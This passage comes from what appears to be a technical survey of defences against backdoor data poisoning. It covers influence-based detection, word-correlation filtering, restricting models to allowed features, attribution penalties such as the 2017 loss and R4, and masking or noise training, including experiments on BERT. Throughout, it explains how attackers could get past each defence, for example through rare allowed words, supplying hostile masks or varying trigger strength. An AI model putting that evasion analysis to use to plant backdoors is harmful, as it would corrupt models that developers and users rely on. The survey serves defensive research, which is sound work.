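where $S$ is the training set. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average output on examples with the feature, for models trained on exactly $k$ other examples that have it. The output here is the margin by which the labelled class beats its closest rival. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

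$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

A successful trigger must be strong at some $k$, because the model responds to it only once there are enough poisoned examples. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is also stronger than every other feature with equally large support. They argue that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to flag the weaker one.

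To apply this, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 and estimated how much each training example affected a network's output on every other example. They then searched for groups of examples that strongly supported one another and removed the highest-scoring tenth of the data. Across eight attack settings, accuracy on triggered images rose from between 10.7% and 75.6% to between 83% and 85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

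The assumption failed in one of the eight settings, where 5% of the data was poisoned. Half of the poisoned examples were enough for the trigger to work fully, so adding one more had no effect and the measured strength was close to zero. The researchers restored the method by training on 30% of the data instead of half, and they removed a fifth of the data in this setting. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which examples they had poisoned, which a real defender would not know.

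A more basic problem is that legitimate features can be strong too. Khaddaj and colleagues illustrate a strong feature with a rare dog breed, because a few photographs of the breed quickly improve accuracy on it. Their method would remove a tenth of even a clean dataset, and might well start with such photographs.

### Filtering words by their correlation with labels

A cheaper statistical test is possible for text, because anyone can count words. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, calculated for each word $a$ and label $y$

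$$z = \frac{\hat p(y \mid a) - p(y)}{\sqrt{p(y)\,(1-p(y))/n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training texts that contain the word, $\hat p(y \mid a)$ is the share of those with label $y$, and $p(y)$ is the label's share of the whole dataset. A word that has nothing to do with the label should score near zero. They discarded texts containing words with extreme scores, typically 18 or more standard deviations from the mean score, and treated grammatical structures in the same way.

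The filter was tested on four text collections with 20% of the training data poisoned. When the triggers were rare strings such as "mb", it cut the attack success rate from at least 99.9% to within 0.2 percentage points of a clean model's rate. It did almost as well when the trigger was a whole inserted sentence.

The filter did worse when the attacker rewrote texts to have an unusual sentence structure. On a collection of news articles, it removed about 93% of the poisoned examples, but those that remained, about 2% of the filtered data, were enough for the attack to succeed 99.5% of the time. The filter also discarded between 3.5% and 37.6% of the clean examples, though accuracy hardly suffered.

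He and colleagues start from the idea that a legitimate feature should be evenly spread across the labels. This can't be literally true, since "gorgeous" is a good reason to think a review is positive. The filter still works because the planted words in these experiments were spread far less evenly than any real word. An attacker could presumably lower a trigger's score by also adding it to some texts with other labels.

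### Knowing what counts as a reason

These are all assumptions about how a trigger will show up statistically. A defender who knows which features are allowed makes a different kind of claim, for example that a hat is no reason to call something a cat, no matter how well hats predict the label.

Knowing which features are legitimate lets a defender separate cases that look alike statistically. The hat and the tennis ball both predict a label and change a network's answer. Anyone who understands the labels can see that the hat is irrelevant to "cat", whereas a tennis ball is what "tennis ball" means. They can also see that the word "tomatoes" is not a criticism of a film.

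A defender who restricts the model to allowed features also doesn't have to find the poisoned examples and can leave them in the dataset. Pichler and colleagues' theorem limits what a detector can do, but this defense doesn't need one.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 film reviews, half of them positive, and the only allowed feature is whether a review contains words of praise. Of the 500 reviews that contain praise, 450 are positive, and of the 500 that don't, 50 are positive, so the feature agrees with the label 90% of the time. The model gives each group its majority label.

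An attacker now takes 20 negative reviews without praise, adds the string "mb" to each and relabels them as positive. If the model is allowed to use "mb", it learns to classify every review containing the string as positive, even negative ones, because all 20 training reviews with the string have that label.

If the developer bars the model from using "mb", the 20 altered reviews look like any other reviews without praise. The share of positives among reviews without praise rises from 10% (50 of 500) to 14% (70 of 500), so the model still classifies them as negative. To flip the majority, the attacker would have to relabel more than 200 reviews instead of 20. Even that would not create a backdoor, because the model would then classify every review as positive, and its accuracy on clean reviews would drop from 90% to 50%.

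The attacker could instead add "mb" to 20 positive reviews that contain no praise and keep their correct labels. The string again determines the model's answer if the model is allowed to use it, and otherwise the poisoning has no effect.

Now suppose the allowed features also include the word "tedious", which none of the original reviews contain. The attacker adds "tedious" instead of "mb" to 20 negative reviews without praise and relabels them as positive. Every review with "tedious" is then positive. Since the model is allowed to use the word, barring everything outside the allowed features doesn't stop it from learning this shortcut.

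| Change to 20 reviews without praise | Positive share the model sees if all features are usable | Positive share the model sees if only allowed features are usable |
|---|---|---|
| "mb" added, negative relabelled as positive | 20 of 20 | 70 of 500 |
| "mb" added, correct positive label kept | 20 of 20 | 50 of 500 |
| "tedious" added, negative relabelled as positive | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

A correlation filter would do badly here. After the relabelling attack, 52% of all labels are positive, and He and colleagues' formula gives "mb" a score of 4.3 for the positive label. Words of praise score 17.0 because they occur in many more reviews, so a filter that removed the highest-scoring feature would remove the only legitimate one. The filter would do better on real sentiment data, where the evidence is spread over thousands of words.

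### Spare capacity

The model in this example is too simple to memorize anything. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) proved a result that also covers larger models. They consider binary classification with a trigger that doesn't change an input's true label and a learner that picks a model with the lowest possible training error. Whether an attack can succeed depends on the memorization capacity of the available models, which is the number of sets of unusual inputs they can label arbitrarily while still labeling ordinary inputs correctly. If this capacity is zero for the inputs that the attacker's triggers can produce, no backdoor attack of this kind can succeed, but if it is at least one, some attack succeeds however much clean data the developer collects.

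One of their cases closely resembles a planted square. A model can read $d$ features, but ordinary data uses only $s$ of them and the rest are always zero. A trigger that switches on an unused feature without changing the others is enough for a backdoor. For linear models with enough unused dimensions, even a random direction works, so the attacker needs no knowledge of the data. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) uses a different model of the data and reaches the related conclusion that the most effective direction for a trigger is the one in which clean inputs vary least.

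If the developer removes the unused features from the model, it can no longer distinguish an input with this trigger from the same input without it. Any model that classifies the original correctly also classifies the triggered copy correctly, so the memorization capacity for this trigger is zero. The model also cannot fit the poisoned labels, so the developer could detect an attack from the high training error. Manoj and Blum assume that clean labels contain no errors, however, and if they do contain errors, the sign of an attack may be faint. In the film-review example, the restricted model gets 100 of the 1,000 training labels wrong without the attack and 120 with it.

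### The conditions for protection

The same argument works for any model of the form $f(x) = h(r(x))$, where $r$ extracts the allowed features and training determines $h$. If the trigger $Z$ is separable from those features, then

$$f(T(x,Z)) = h(r(T(x,Z))) = h(r(x)) = f(x).$$

The trigger has no effect, whatever the attacker did to the training data, though wrong labels can still make $h$ slightly worse. This protection depends on four conditions:

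1. The allowed set is correct, so everything in it is a valid ground for the decision.
2. The allowed set suffices for the task.
3. The trigger lies outside the allowed set.
4. The constraint is actually enforced, so the output depends on nothing else.

An allowed set that is too broad lets shortcuts through. For example, a developer who allowed every noun in a film review would have allowed "tomatoes", and with it a shortcut that no attacker planted. A set that is too narrow lowers accuracy on every input to prevent an attack that may never come. This is hard to avoid because, as Khaddaj and colleagues note, many features that matter for accuracy occur in only a few examples, and a person writing a list will probably forget some of them.

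Methods differ in how strictly they keep a model from using a disallowed input. Deleting the input guarantees that the model cannot use it, whereas an attribution penalty only discourages its use. Training a network to ignore one known trigger is a weaker safeguard than either. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports that other patterns still activated the backdoor after the original trigger's success rate had dropped to chance.

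### Shortcuts inside the allowed features

The condition that the trigger lies outside the allowed set is the one an attacker can most easily break on purpose, and there are two ways to do it. The attacker can add something that really is evidence for the wrong class, like the tennis ball. Seddik and Seddik calculated how well this works with no poisoning at all. In their model of two clouds of points, the attack success rate is then

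$$\Phi(-S - \alpha T \rho).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $S$ is the distance from a class's centre to the boundary, measured in units of the noise. The trigger's size in the same units is $\alpha T$, and $\rho$ is its alignment with the difference between the classes, from $-1$ to $1$. With $S = 2$, a trigger unrelated to that difference ($\rho = 0$) succeeds 2.3% of the time, which is the model's ordinary error rate. A trigger of size 4 that points straight at the other class succeeds 97.7% of the time. It moves an input from the centre of one class to the centre of the other, so the changed answer is arguably correct. Seddik and Seddik don't count this as a backdoor.

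The other way is to teach the model a false meaning for a rare allowed feature, as with "tedious". Adding a criticism to a negative review leaves it negative, so this is a true backdoor, and it uses only features that the developer approved. A rule that "tedious" may never raise the score would stop this attack, but it would not stop an attack that used a rare word of praise.

Otherwise the developer depends on clean examples that show what the feature really means. If 15 genuine negative reviews without praise had also used "tedious", 20 of the 35 reviews with the word would be positive and the attack would still work. With 30 such reviews, only 20 of 50 would be positive and the attack would fail. An attacker will therefore look for allowed features that rarely appear. The developer can respond by dropping features that occur in too few examples, but this also removes rare features that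 are useful.

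## Penalizing attribution to disallowed features

An attribution penalty leaves the disallowed features in the input but raises the loss when the network uses them. Ross and colleagues preferred this to deleting the features because masks drawn by people contain mistakes, and a network can still make some use of a wrongly penalized pixel. This also helps an attacker, because the network will use a planted shortcut whenever that lowers the rest of the loss by more than it raises the penalty.

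### The 2017 loss, term by term

The loss that Ross and colleagues minimize has three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{reasons}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{decay}}.$$

The first is the ordinary loss for wrong answers,

$$L_{\text{answers}} = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk},$$

where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ has label $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives to that label. A stop sign relabelled "speed limit" adds $-\log 0.01 \approx 4.6$ to this term if the network gives the false label a probability of 1%. Once the network has learned to use the yellow square, the same example adds almost nothing. This term therefore rewards the shortcut.

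The second term, the attribution penalty, works against it:

$$L_{\text{reasons}} = \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\,\gamma_{nd}^2, \qquad \gamma_{nd} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log p_{nk}.$$

Here $\gamma_{nd}$ measures how much the log-probabilities, summed over all classes, change when feature $d$ of example $n$ changes slightly. The mask $A$ keeps only the disallowed features in the sum. Ross and colleagues considered making the gradients of allowed features large instead, but decided against it because even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when an input is far from a class boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

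The logarithm matters, as a model with two classes shows. Let the probability of one class be $p$, computed from a weighted sum of the features with weight $w_d$ on feature $d$. Then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_d} = p(1-p)\,w_d, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = (1-2p)\,w_d.$$

If the yellow square makes the model 99% confident, the gradient of the probability is only $0.0099\,w_d$, so penalizing it would have little effect. The gradient of the summed log-probabilities is $-0.98\,w_d$. Ross and colleagues found that penalizing log-probabilities worked best in practice.

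The last term, weight decay, is the sum of the squared weights, $\sum_i \theta_i^2$, and penalizes large weights anywhere in the network. Later work found that the method depends heavily on this term.

The developer also has to choose the penalty strength $\lambda_1$, usually by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out data. If those data contain the same shortcut, this procedure favours a network that uses it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equally large. A tenfold error made little difference in their tests, but a far stronger penalty left the network no better than guessing.

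On the handwritten digits with grey swatches, masks over the swatches raised test accuracy from 55% to that of a network trained on digits without swatches. This dataset resembles the attacks that give every class its own pattern, because every training image has a swatch and a correct label. Other attacks plant a backdoor by relabelling a few examples. In a linear model, the penalty should easily defeat such a backdoor, because a weight on the trigger is penalized on every masked example but helps fit only the few poisoned ones. A neural network can avoid most of this penalty, because its response to the trigger need not have the same slope everywhere.

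### Changing the attribution method

Later methods mostly kept this structure and replaced the input gradient. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares several of them. One penalizes Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image from the activity of a late layer. Another uses influence functions, which estimate how training examples affect a prediction. Rieger and colleagues' method uses contextual decomposition, which splits the output into a part due to the masked features and a part due to the rest. HINT, from *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019), rewards the network for giving importance to the regions people looked at.

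Friedrich and colleagues trained networks on images of digits with swatches and used three methods to measure how much attribution fell on the swatch. The third, LIME, fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of an image.

| Training | Test accuracy | Swatch score, input gradient | Swatch score, Grad-CAM | Swatch score, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9% | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
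| Penalty on input gradients | 98.8% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| Penalty on influence functions | 99.1% | 2.0% | 15.2% | 37.7% |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | 97.1% | 15.0% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| Reward for attention to the digit (HINT) | 96.6% | 11.9% | 46.8% | 53.8% |

The score fell to zero only when the penalty and the measurement used the same attribution method. Training had optimized that score directly, so a zero is weak evidence that the network ignores the swatch. Test accuracy is better evidence here, because it matches the 98.8% of a network trained without swatches.

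Rewarding attention to the right region was less reliable than penalizing attention to the wrong one. On images of clothing with swatches, penalizing input gradients on the swatch raised test accuracy from 58.3% to 89.4%. HINT, which rewards attention to the garment but doesn't stop the network from also using the swatch, left accuracy at 58.2%.

Penalties can also improve a model's attributions more than its behaviour. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) found average accuracy gains of at most 1.6 percentage points from penalties, compared with up to 4.8 from also training on images that showed only the allowed region.

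### Flat at the training points

The penalty acts on the slope of the network's output at the training examples, and a function can be flat at every example and still change between them. Let $s$ be the brightness of a trigger, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible). Two ordinary artificial neurons can compute

$$g(s) = \max(0,\,10s-4) - \max(0,\,10s-5),$$

which is 0 up to $s = 0.4$, climbs to 1 at $s = 0.5$ and then stays there. Clean training images have $s = 0$ and poisoned ones have $s = 1$. The slope is zero at both values, so the penalty is zero too, although adding the trigger changes the output by 1.

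In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) showed the effect in a small experiment. They wanted a network to classify two-dimensional points by the horizontal coordinate and ignore the vertical one, so a correct boundary would be a vertical line. They penalized the gradient in the vertical direction at every training point. Without weight decay, the boundary ran almost vertically past each training point but curved in between, so moving a point straight up could still change its predicted class. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

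They also proved a theorem for a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth function to data. Its length scale determines how far one has to move before the function can change much. Let $\tau$ be the average of one over the squared length scale, so that a small $\tau$ means a very smooth function. Suppose that the fitted function $f$ has zero slope in the disallowed direction $x_2$ at every training point. Then

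$$f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1,x_2) \;\ge\; 2\,\delta\,\tau\;\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2 x_2^5\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the change in the disallowed feature and $\Theta$ stands for a quantity that grows in proportion to the expression in brackets. The developer can make the right-hand side small only by making $\tau$ small. The proof uses several approximations, and $\Theta$ hides constants that depend on the labels, so the result is better read as a rule about scaling than as an exact guarantee.

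In a neural network, weight decay does the smoothing. It can't be applied only to the disallowed features, so it also makes the network less able to respond to fine detail in the allowed ones. Heo and colleagues found a similar dependence in networks with one hidden layer. Even with zero gradients on the disallowed features at every training point, the output can change by an amount that grows with the squared size of the weights and the distance moved. A neuron that is inactive on a training image contributes nothing to the gradient there, but a trigger can switch it on. The trigger detectors that Gu and colleagues found in their networks are inactive on clean images.

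Smoothing has drawbacks on real data. On photographs of skin lesions, the 2017 loss raised accuracy on benign lesions without a coloured patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on cancerous lesions from 79.6% to 63.2%. Training also took 2.3 times as long.

Heo and colleagues then made the digit task harder by having the decoy fill half of each image and randomly swapping the positions of the decoy and digit. Worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the worst digit) was 10.5% with ordinary training and 46.2% with the 2017 loss. Adding training on altered copies of the disallowed half raised it to 95.8%. A defender may not be able to choose settings as they did, because they used images with mismatched decoys, which a developer can make only by knowing the trigger. When Heo and colleagues varied the penalty strength in a separate check, the 2017 loss reached only 21.5% to 36.2%.

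An attacker who knows about the penalty can therefore train the network on a trigger of one strength and attack with another. Turner and colleagues did this for a different reason, training on a faint trigger and testing with a fully visible one. The penalty flattens the network's response around the faint trigger, but it controls the response to the visible one only to the extent that the network is smooth. The attacker still needs the training examples to teach the network some response to the trigger.

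### Penalizing the steepest nearby gradient

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, tried to repair this with a method they call R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". It replaces the gradient at the training example with the largest gradient anywhere in a neighbourhood:

$$\lambda \max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\; \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m\odot \xi)\big\|.$$

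Here $m$ is the mask for example $x$, $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature, and $\xi$ is a change of size at most $\epsilon$. Because of the mask, only disallowed features move and only their gradients contribute to the penalty. In the example with two neurons, the slope is 10 between $s = 0.4$ and $s = 0.5$. A neighbourhood of radius 0.5 around either a clean or a poisoned image reaches that stretch, so the penalty is no longer zero.

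Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it in three ways:

- The sampled version tries several random changes to the disallowed features and keeps the worst result.
- The adversarial version starts from the training example and repeatedly changes the disallowed features in the direction that most increases the penalty, staying within the neighbourhood.
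- The certified version gives each disallowed feature a range of values, from $x-\epsilon$ to $x+\epsilon$, and calculates the range of possible results at every layer, first forwards to the output and then backwards to the gradient.

Random sampling and adversarial search can both miss the steepest point, so they underestimate the maximum. The certified version overestimates it because the ranges widen at each layer to include combinations that no single input could produce. The certified version needs at most four times the computation of an ordinary forward and backward pass.

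Ghitu and colleagues' formulas for these versions on images measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the training example. A shortcut with the same slope everywhere would score zero, so a developer who implements R4 should also penalize the gradient at the example itself.

They tested the method on swatched digits, skin images with artificial swatches, real skin-lesion and plant photographs, and film reviews. The worst-group accuracies were as follows.

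| Training | Digits with swatches | Skin images with swatches | Skin lesions | Plants | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% | 48.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% | 0.1% |
| 2017 loss | 85.4% | 68.3% | 63.0% | 64.8% | 64.7% |
| R4, sampled | 88.9% | 69.5% | 78.2% | 66.5% | 74.0% |
| R4, adversarial | 89.5% | 70.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% | 83.0% |
| R4, certified | 94.7% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 82.3% | no result |

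No version was best everywhere, and some results varied widely between runs. The standard deviation was 29 points for sampled R4 on the plants and 12 for adversarial R4 on the film reviews. On the skin lesions, sampled R4 avoided the usual drop in overall accuracy. It averaged 87.3% over the groups, compared with 82.0% for ordinary training and 72.5% for the 2017 loss.

In the film-review dataset, Ghitu and colleagues put the word "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. In the test reviews, they inserted one of the two words at random. With ordinary training, the language model BERT averaged 50.0% accuracy over the groups and 0.1% on the worst group, so it must have relied almost entirely on the added word. R4 needs a different kind of neighbourhood for text because words, unlike images, can't be varied by changing their brightness.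 Its adversarial version replaces each suspect word with others from a list of words already known to be spurious. The method therefore relies on a forbidden list and would not penalize a trigger, such as "mb", that is missing from it.

These figures come from tests with random swatches and words, so they are not attack success rates. An attacker would pick the shade or word that works best against a particular input. A few combinations of digit and shade could fail much more often than the worst-group accuracy of 94.7% suggests.

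### What the certificate covers

The certified version can give a guarantee about a single input. Suppose that the gradient of a class score with respect to the disallowed features never exceeds $G$ within the neighbourhood of $x$. If $x'$ differs from $x$ only in those features and lies in the neighbourhood, the mean value theorem gives

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \;\le\; G\,\|x'-x\|.$$

Ghitu and colleagues derive a looser bound, partly by inferring a limit on second derivatives from the limit on first derivatives. That inference doesn't hold in general, but the simpler bound doesn't depend on it.

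For example, if a swatch has 16 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon = 1$, the neighbourhood includes every possible swatch in that position, and none is further away than $\sqrt{16} = 4$. With $G = 0.05$, each class score can change by at most 0.2. If the leading class is more than 0.4 ahead of every other, no pattern in those 16 pixels can change the answer, whatever the attacker did to the training data.

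The guarantee covers only changes of up to $\epsilon$ to pixels in the mask, so it does not cover a trigger elsewhere in the image. It also holds only for the input the developer calculated it for, so each new photograph needs its own mask and calculation. Providing the masks is easy if they always cover the corners, but hard if someone has to outline a lesion in each photograph.

The bound must also be small enough to be useful. Ghitu and colleagues report the average width of the range that the calculation allows for each disallowed feature's gradient. Certified R4 reduced the average width from 497 to 0.9 on the digits, and from 6,742 to 1.3 on the skin images with swatches. On the plant photographs, certified R4 had the best worst-group accuracy, but the average width was still 89, which rules out very little.

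The certified networks were all small by current standards. The digit network had one hidden layer of 512 units, and the largest network had four convolutional and three fully connected layers. For BERT and the 18-layer image network ResNet-18, Ghitu and colleagues report only the sampled and adversarial versions, which provide no guarantees. Heo and colleagues recommend this kind of range calculation only for networks with fewer than four layers.

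Certified R4 was sensitive to model size even within this range. When Ghitu and colleagues added or removed layers, its worst-group accuracy dropped quickly, while the allowed range of the gradients stayed close to zero. They suspect a trade-off between the two. A developer who watched only the certificate would not notice the loss of accuracy.

### Missing and careless masks

All of these methods assume the masks already exist, and good masks take a lot of work to make. The 2017 loss can work with few of them. On tiny colour images that could be classified equally well by either of two rules, Ross and colleagues masked the pixels used by the rule the network always learned, and the network switched to the other rule. This took about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the dataset. When they included masked examples in every training batch, 50 were enough.

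Ghitu and colleagues found that R4 could suppress shortcuts with masks on only 20% of the training examples. On the swatched digits, the certified version did about equally well at every nonzero share of masked examples. This is plausible because the same weights process every image, so a network that learns to ignore corner pixels in some images will tend to ignore them in the rest.

In Ghitu and colleagues' first attempt at this experiment, worst-group accuracy barely changed with the share of masks for any method that used weight decay. On the digits, it changed much more with the amount of weight decay, which suggested that weight decay accounted for much of the accuracy. When they reduced weight decay in proportion to the masks, the performance of the 2017 loss fell rapidly as masks became scarcer. Some of the success that earlier research credited to masks may therefore be due to smoothing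 from weight decay.

Experiments with wrong masks support this suspicion. Friedrich and colleagues compared correct masks with arbitrary ones on the swatched digits. For the 2017 loss, accuracy rose by 19.9 points with correct masks and by 3.3 with arbitrary ones, so the content of the masks mattered. For contextual decomposition, the gains were 18.2 and 17.8 points, so the content contributed almost nothing. For the penalty on influence functions, arbitrary masks lowered accuracy by 22.1 points. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) reports a similar failure in systems that answer questions about images. When trained to attend to regions that people had considered irrelevant, HINT and a related method came within 0.3% of their results with relevant regions.

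Ghitu and colleagues also damaged the masks for R4 in four ways. Enlarging them did the most harm, because an enlarged mask penalizes allowed features too. Moving them, either slightly or far from the swatch, also reduced accuracy, especially where the masks were large. Shrinking them had little effect, which is surprising because the uncovered part of a swatch still reveals the label. General smoothing may again be part of the explanation. Ghitu and colleagues advise developers to prioritize the quality of masks over their number.

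### When the attacker supplies the masks

Developers often obtain annotations from the same source as the data, so an attacker who contributes poisoned images may also contribute their masks. The attacker's simplest option is to leave the trigger unmasked on those images. The result with 20% of masks is weak evidence that the penalty would work in this case, because every digit in that experiment had a swatch and the missing masks were chosen at random. If only 75 of 50,000 images contained the trigger, as in one of Turner and colleagues' attacks, masks on a random 20% of images would cover the trigger in about 15 of the 75. An attacker who chose which images to leave unmasked would make sure that the trigger was never covered.

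Masks on the clean images may still help if they include the trigger's location. With the 2017 loss, they only require a flat response on images without the trigger, and a single neuron that switches on at $s = 0.5$ meets that requirement. R4 would detect the neuron's slope from a clean image if $\epsilon$ is larger than 0.5. But an attacker who also supplies the masks for the clean images can leave the trigger's location out of all of them.

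A bolder attacker would mask the allowed features. This could be effective, because in the experiment with colour images two rules fitted the labels and the masks determined which one the network learned. If the rules were "shape and lettering" and "yellow square", masks over the lettering would push the network towards the square, and the penalty would strengthen the backdoor. Anyone who looked at such masks would notice them, but a slightly enlarged mask that cuts into the lettering looks like carelessness, and enlargement was the most damaging of the four errors.

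The attacker can also supply masks that are correct but incomplete. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that a model prevented from using one shortcut may rely more on another. An attacker could plant an obvious pattern with an accurate mask and a faint pattern with no mask. The developer would see the penalty work on the obvious pattern while it increased the network's reliance on the faint one.

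The mask experiments of Friedrich and colleagues and of Ghitu and colleagues cover careless annotators, not hostile ones. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) comes closer to the hostile case, but only in theory. In its setting, a teacher corrects the learner by naming a feature that distinguishes two examples with different labels, and some of the feedback breaks the rules. Even when an adversary chooses these exceptions, the maximum number of mistakes Sabato's algorithm can make grows linearly with the number of exceptions, whereas the bound for earlier algorithms grew quadratically. The result applies to algorithms designed for this kind of teaching and doesn't carry over to a neural network with a gradient penalty.

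A developer can avoid most of the problem by not accepting masks from whoever supplies the data. With a fixed rule, such as masking the corners of every digit image, an attacker has no control over the masks. If the allowed region varies between images, the developer's staff can draw masks for a random sample and compare them with the supplied ones. Using software to find the region is a weaker substitute, because an attacker who controls the image can influence what the software detects.

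## Removing or randomizing disallowed input during training

A developer with trustworthy masks can also use them to edit the training images. If the developer removes the background of a stop sign, or changes it each time the sign appears, the network gains little from relying on the background. Because these methods change the training data, they don't need an attribution score to measure which features the network uses.

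### Blanking and swapping

In foreground-only training, the developer replaces every disallowed pixel with a fixed colour:

$$x_e = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot b.$$

Here $m$ is the mask, with 1 for disallowed pixels and 0 for allowed ones, and $b$ is the fixed colour, often the dataset average.

The blanked area can become a shortcut if its shape depends on the label. In the skin-cancer data, only benign images have coloured patches, so blanking just the patches would leave patch-shaped holes only in those images. Blanking everything outside the lesion avoids this. Another option is to fill the disallowed region with pixels from a randomly chosen training image. A planted trigger then still appears, but in images with every label.

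A network trained only on edited images may do badly on ordinary photographs, so a developer may want to train on the originals too, but this can preserve a backdoor. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 images in ten equal classes. An attacker picks a target class, adds a trigger to the disallowed region of 500 images from the other classes, and relabels them as the target class. That class now has 5,500 images, or 11% of the dataset.

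| Training images | Images with the trigger | Share of these with the target label |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 500 | 100% |
| Originals and blanked copies | 500 | 100% |
| Originals and swapped copies | about 1,000 | about 55.5% |
| Swapped copies only | about 500 | about 11% |
| Blanked copies only | 0 | – |

If the developer trains on both the originals and the blanked copies, a network can use the trigger when it is present and the sign's shape and lettering when it is not. This strategy fits every image except the 500 blanked copies with wrong labels. The trigger becomes uninformative only when the developer drops the originals. All the methods below that use a developer's mask keep the originals.

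### Noise that averages out

Heo and colleagues treated a mask as a list of pixels that should be free to change without affecting the answer. Their training objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big\{\ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\varepsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + m_n\odot\varepsilon),\,y_n\big)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on image $x_n$ with label $y_n$. The second is the loss after the most harmful change $\varepsilon$ to the disallowed pixels, where no pixel may change by more than $\kappa$. $\alpha$ balances the two terms, and $\theta$ is the network's weights.

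Finding the most harmful change exactly is too hard for a network of useful size. Avg-Ex, the substitute that needs the least compute, adds random noise to the disallowed pixels several times and averages the loss. This method can provably fail badly when there are many disallowed features.

Suppose a linear model has to predict a number $y$ from $D$ disallowed features and one allowed feature. Each disallowed feature equals $y$ exactly, while the allowed feature equals $y$ plus a random error with variance $1/K$. During training, the developer adds independent noise with variance 1 to each disallowed feature. The fitted weights are then

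$$w_{\text{allowed}} = \frac{K}{D+K}, \qquad w_{\text{disallowed}} = \frac{1}{D+K}\ \text{ each}.$$

With one disallowed feature and $K=10$, the allowed feature gets a weight of $10/11$, or about 0.91, so the noise works as intended. With 100 disallowed features, it gets only $10/110$, or about 0.09, and the disallowed features together get the remaining 0.91.

This happens because independent noise averages out. The mean of the 100 noisy disallowed features has an error variance of $1/100$, compared with $1/10$ for the allowed feature, so it is still the better estimate. Adding noise to the fitted model's disallowed features typically moves its output by about 0.09, but an attacker can move it by 0.91 by raising all 100 by one unit, a coordinated change that random noise almost never produces.

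A developer could add much stronger noise. In this example, a variance of 90 would restore the allowed feature's weight to 0.9. Shifting all 100 features by the same random amount would also work, and a variance of only 1 would give the allowed feature a weight of $10/11$. Swapping in the region from another image resembles this shared shift, because the whole region changes together.

### Searching for the worst change

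Heo and colleagues' PGD-Ex uses projected gradient descent to search for a harmful change to the disallowed pixels. At each step, it calculates how the loss depends on each of these pixels, shifts them slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and moves any pixel that has left the permitted range back to the edge of that range. After seven steps, the network trains on the altered image with its original label. In the linear example, the search would push all 100 features in the same direction, exposing the model's reliance on them.

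This search can miss a neural network's reliance on a trigger. The pair of neurons described earlier does not respond to a trigger until the trigger's brightness reaches 0.4, so a search that starts from a clean image has no slope to follow and may never reach the trigger. Starting from several random points would make this failure less likely.

IBP-Ex (IBP stands for interval bound propagation) gives each disallowed pixel a range of values, as certified R4 does, but calculates the resulting range for each class score instead of the gradient, without a search. Suppose the "stop" score for a photograph of a stop sign lies between 2 and 5, and the "speed limit" score between 1 and 4. IBP-Ex trains on the worst combination, 2 for "stop" and 4 for "speed limit", which gives the correct label a probability of only 12%. There may be no real image that produces this combination, so the method can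 penalize a network that already ignores the region. But if training pushes the lowest "stop" score above the highest "speed limit" score, no change to the disallowed pixels within their ranges can turn the answer into "speed limit".

Both methods aim to reduce reliance on disallowed features without smoothing the whole network. For the Gaussian process in which a gradient penalty needed strong smoothing, Heo and colleagues derived the bound

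$$|f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)| \;\le\; 2\,C\,\tau\,\delta_{\max}\,f_{\max}.$$

As before, $x_2$ is the disallowed feature and a small $\tau$ means a smooth function. $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance between an input and the training points, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. $C$ measures the gaps left by training, as the greatest distance along $x_2$ from any input to the nearest input with low loss. If $\tau$, $\delta_{\max}$ and $f_{\max}$ all equal 1, reducing $C$ from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the limit on the output's change from 1 to 0.1 without making the function smoother.

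The bound is at best a guide, because nobody can measure $C$ over every possible input and the proof ignores that different training points' contributions to the slope of $f$ can cancel out. It still shows that training has to cover the values of $x_2$ that an attacker might use.

### The 2023 comparison

Heo and colleagues compared these methods on plant photographs, skin lesions and the digits described earlier, where a decoy filled half of each image. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

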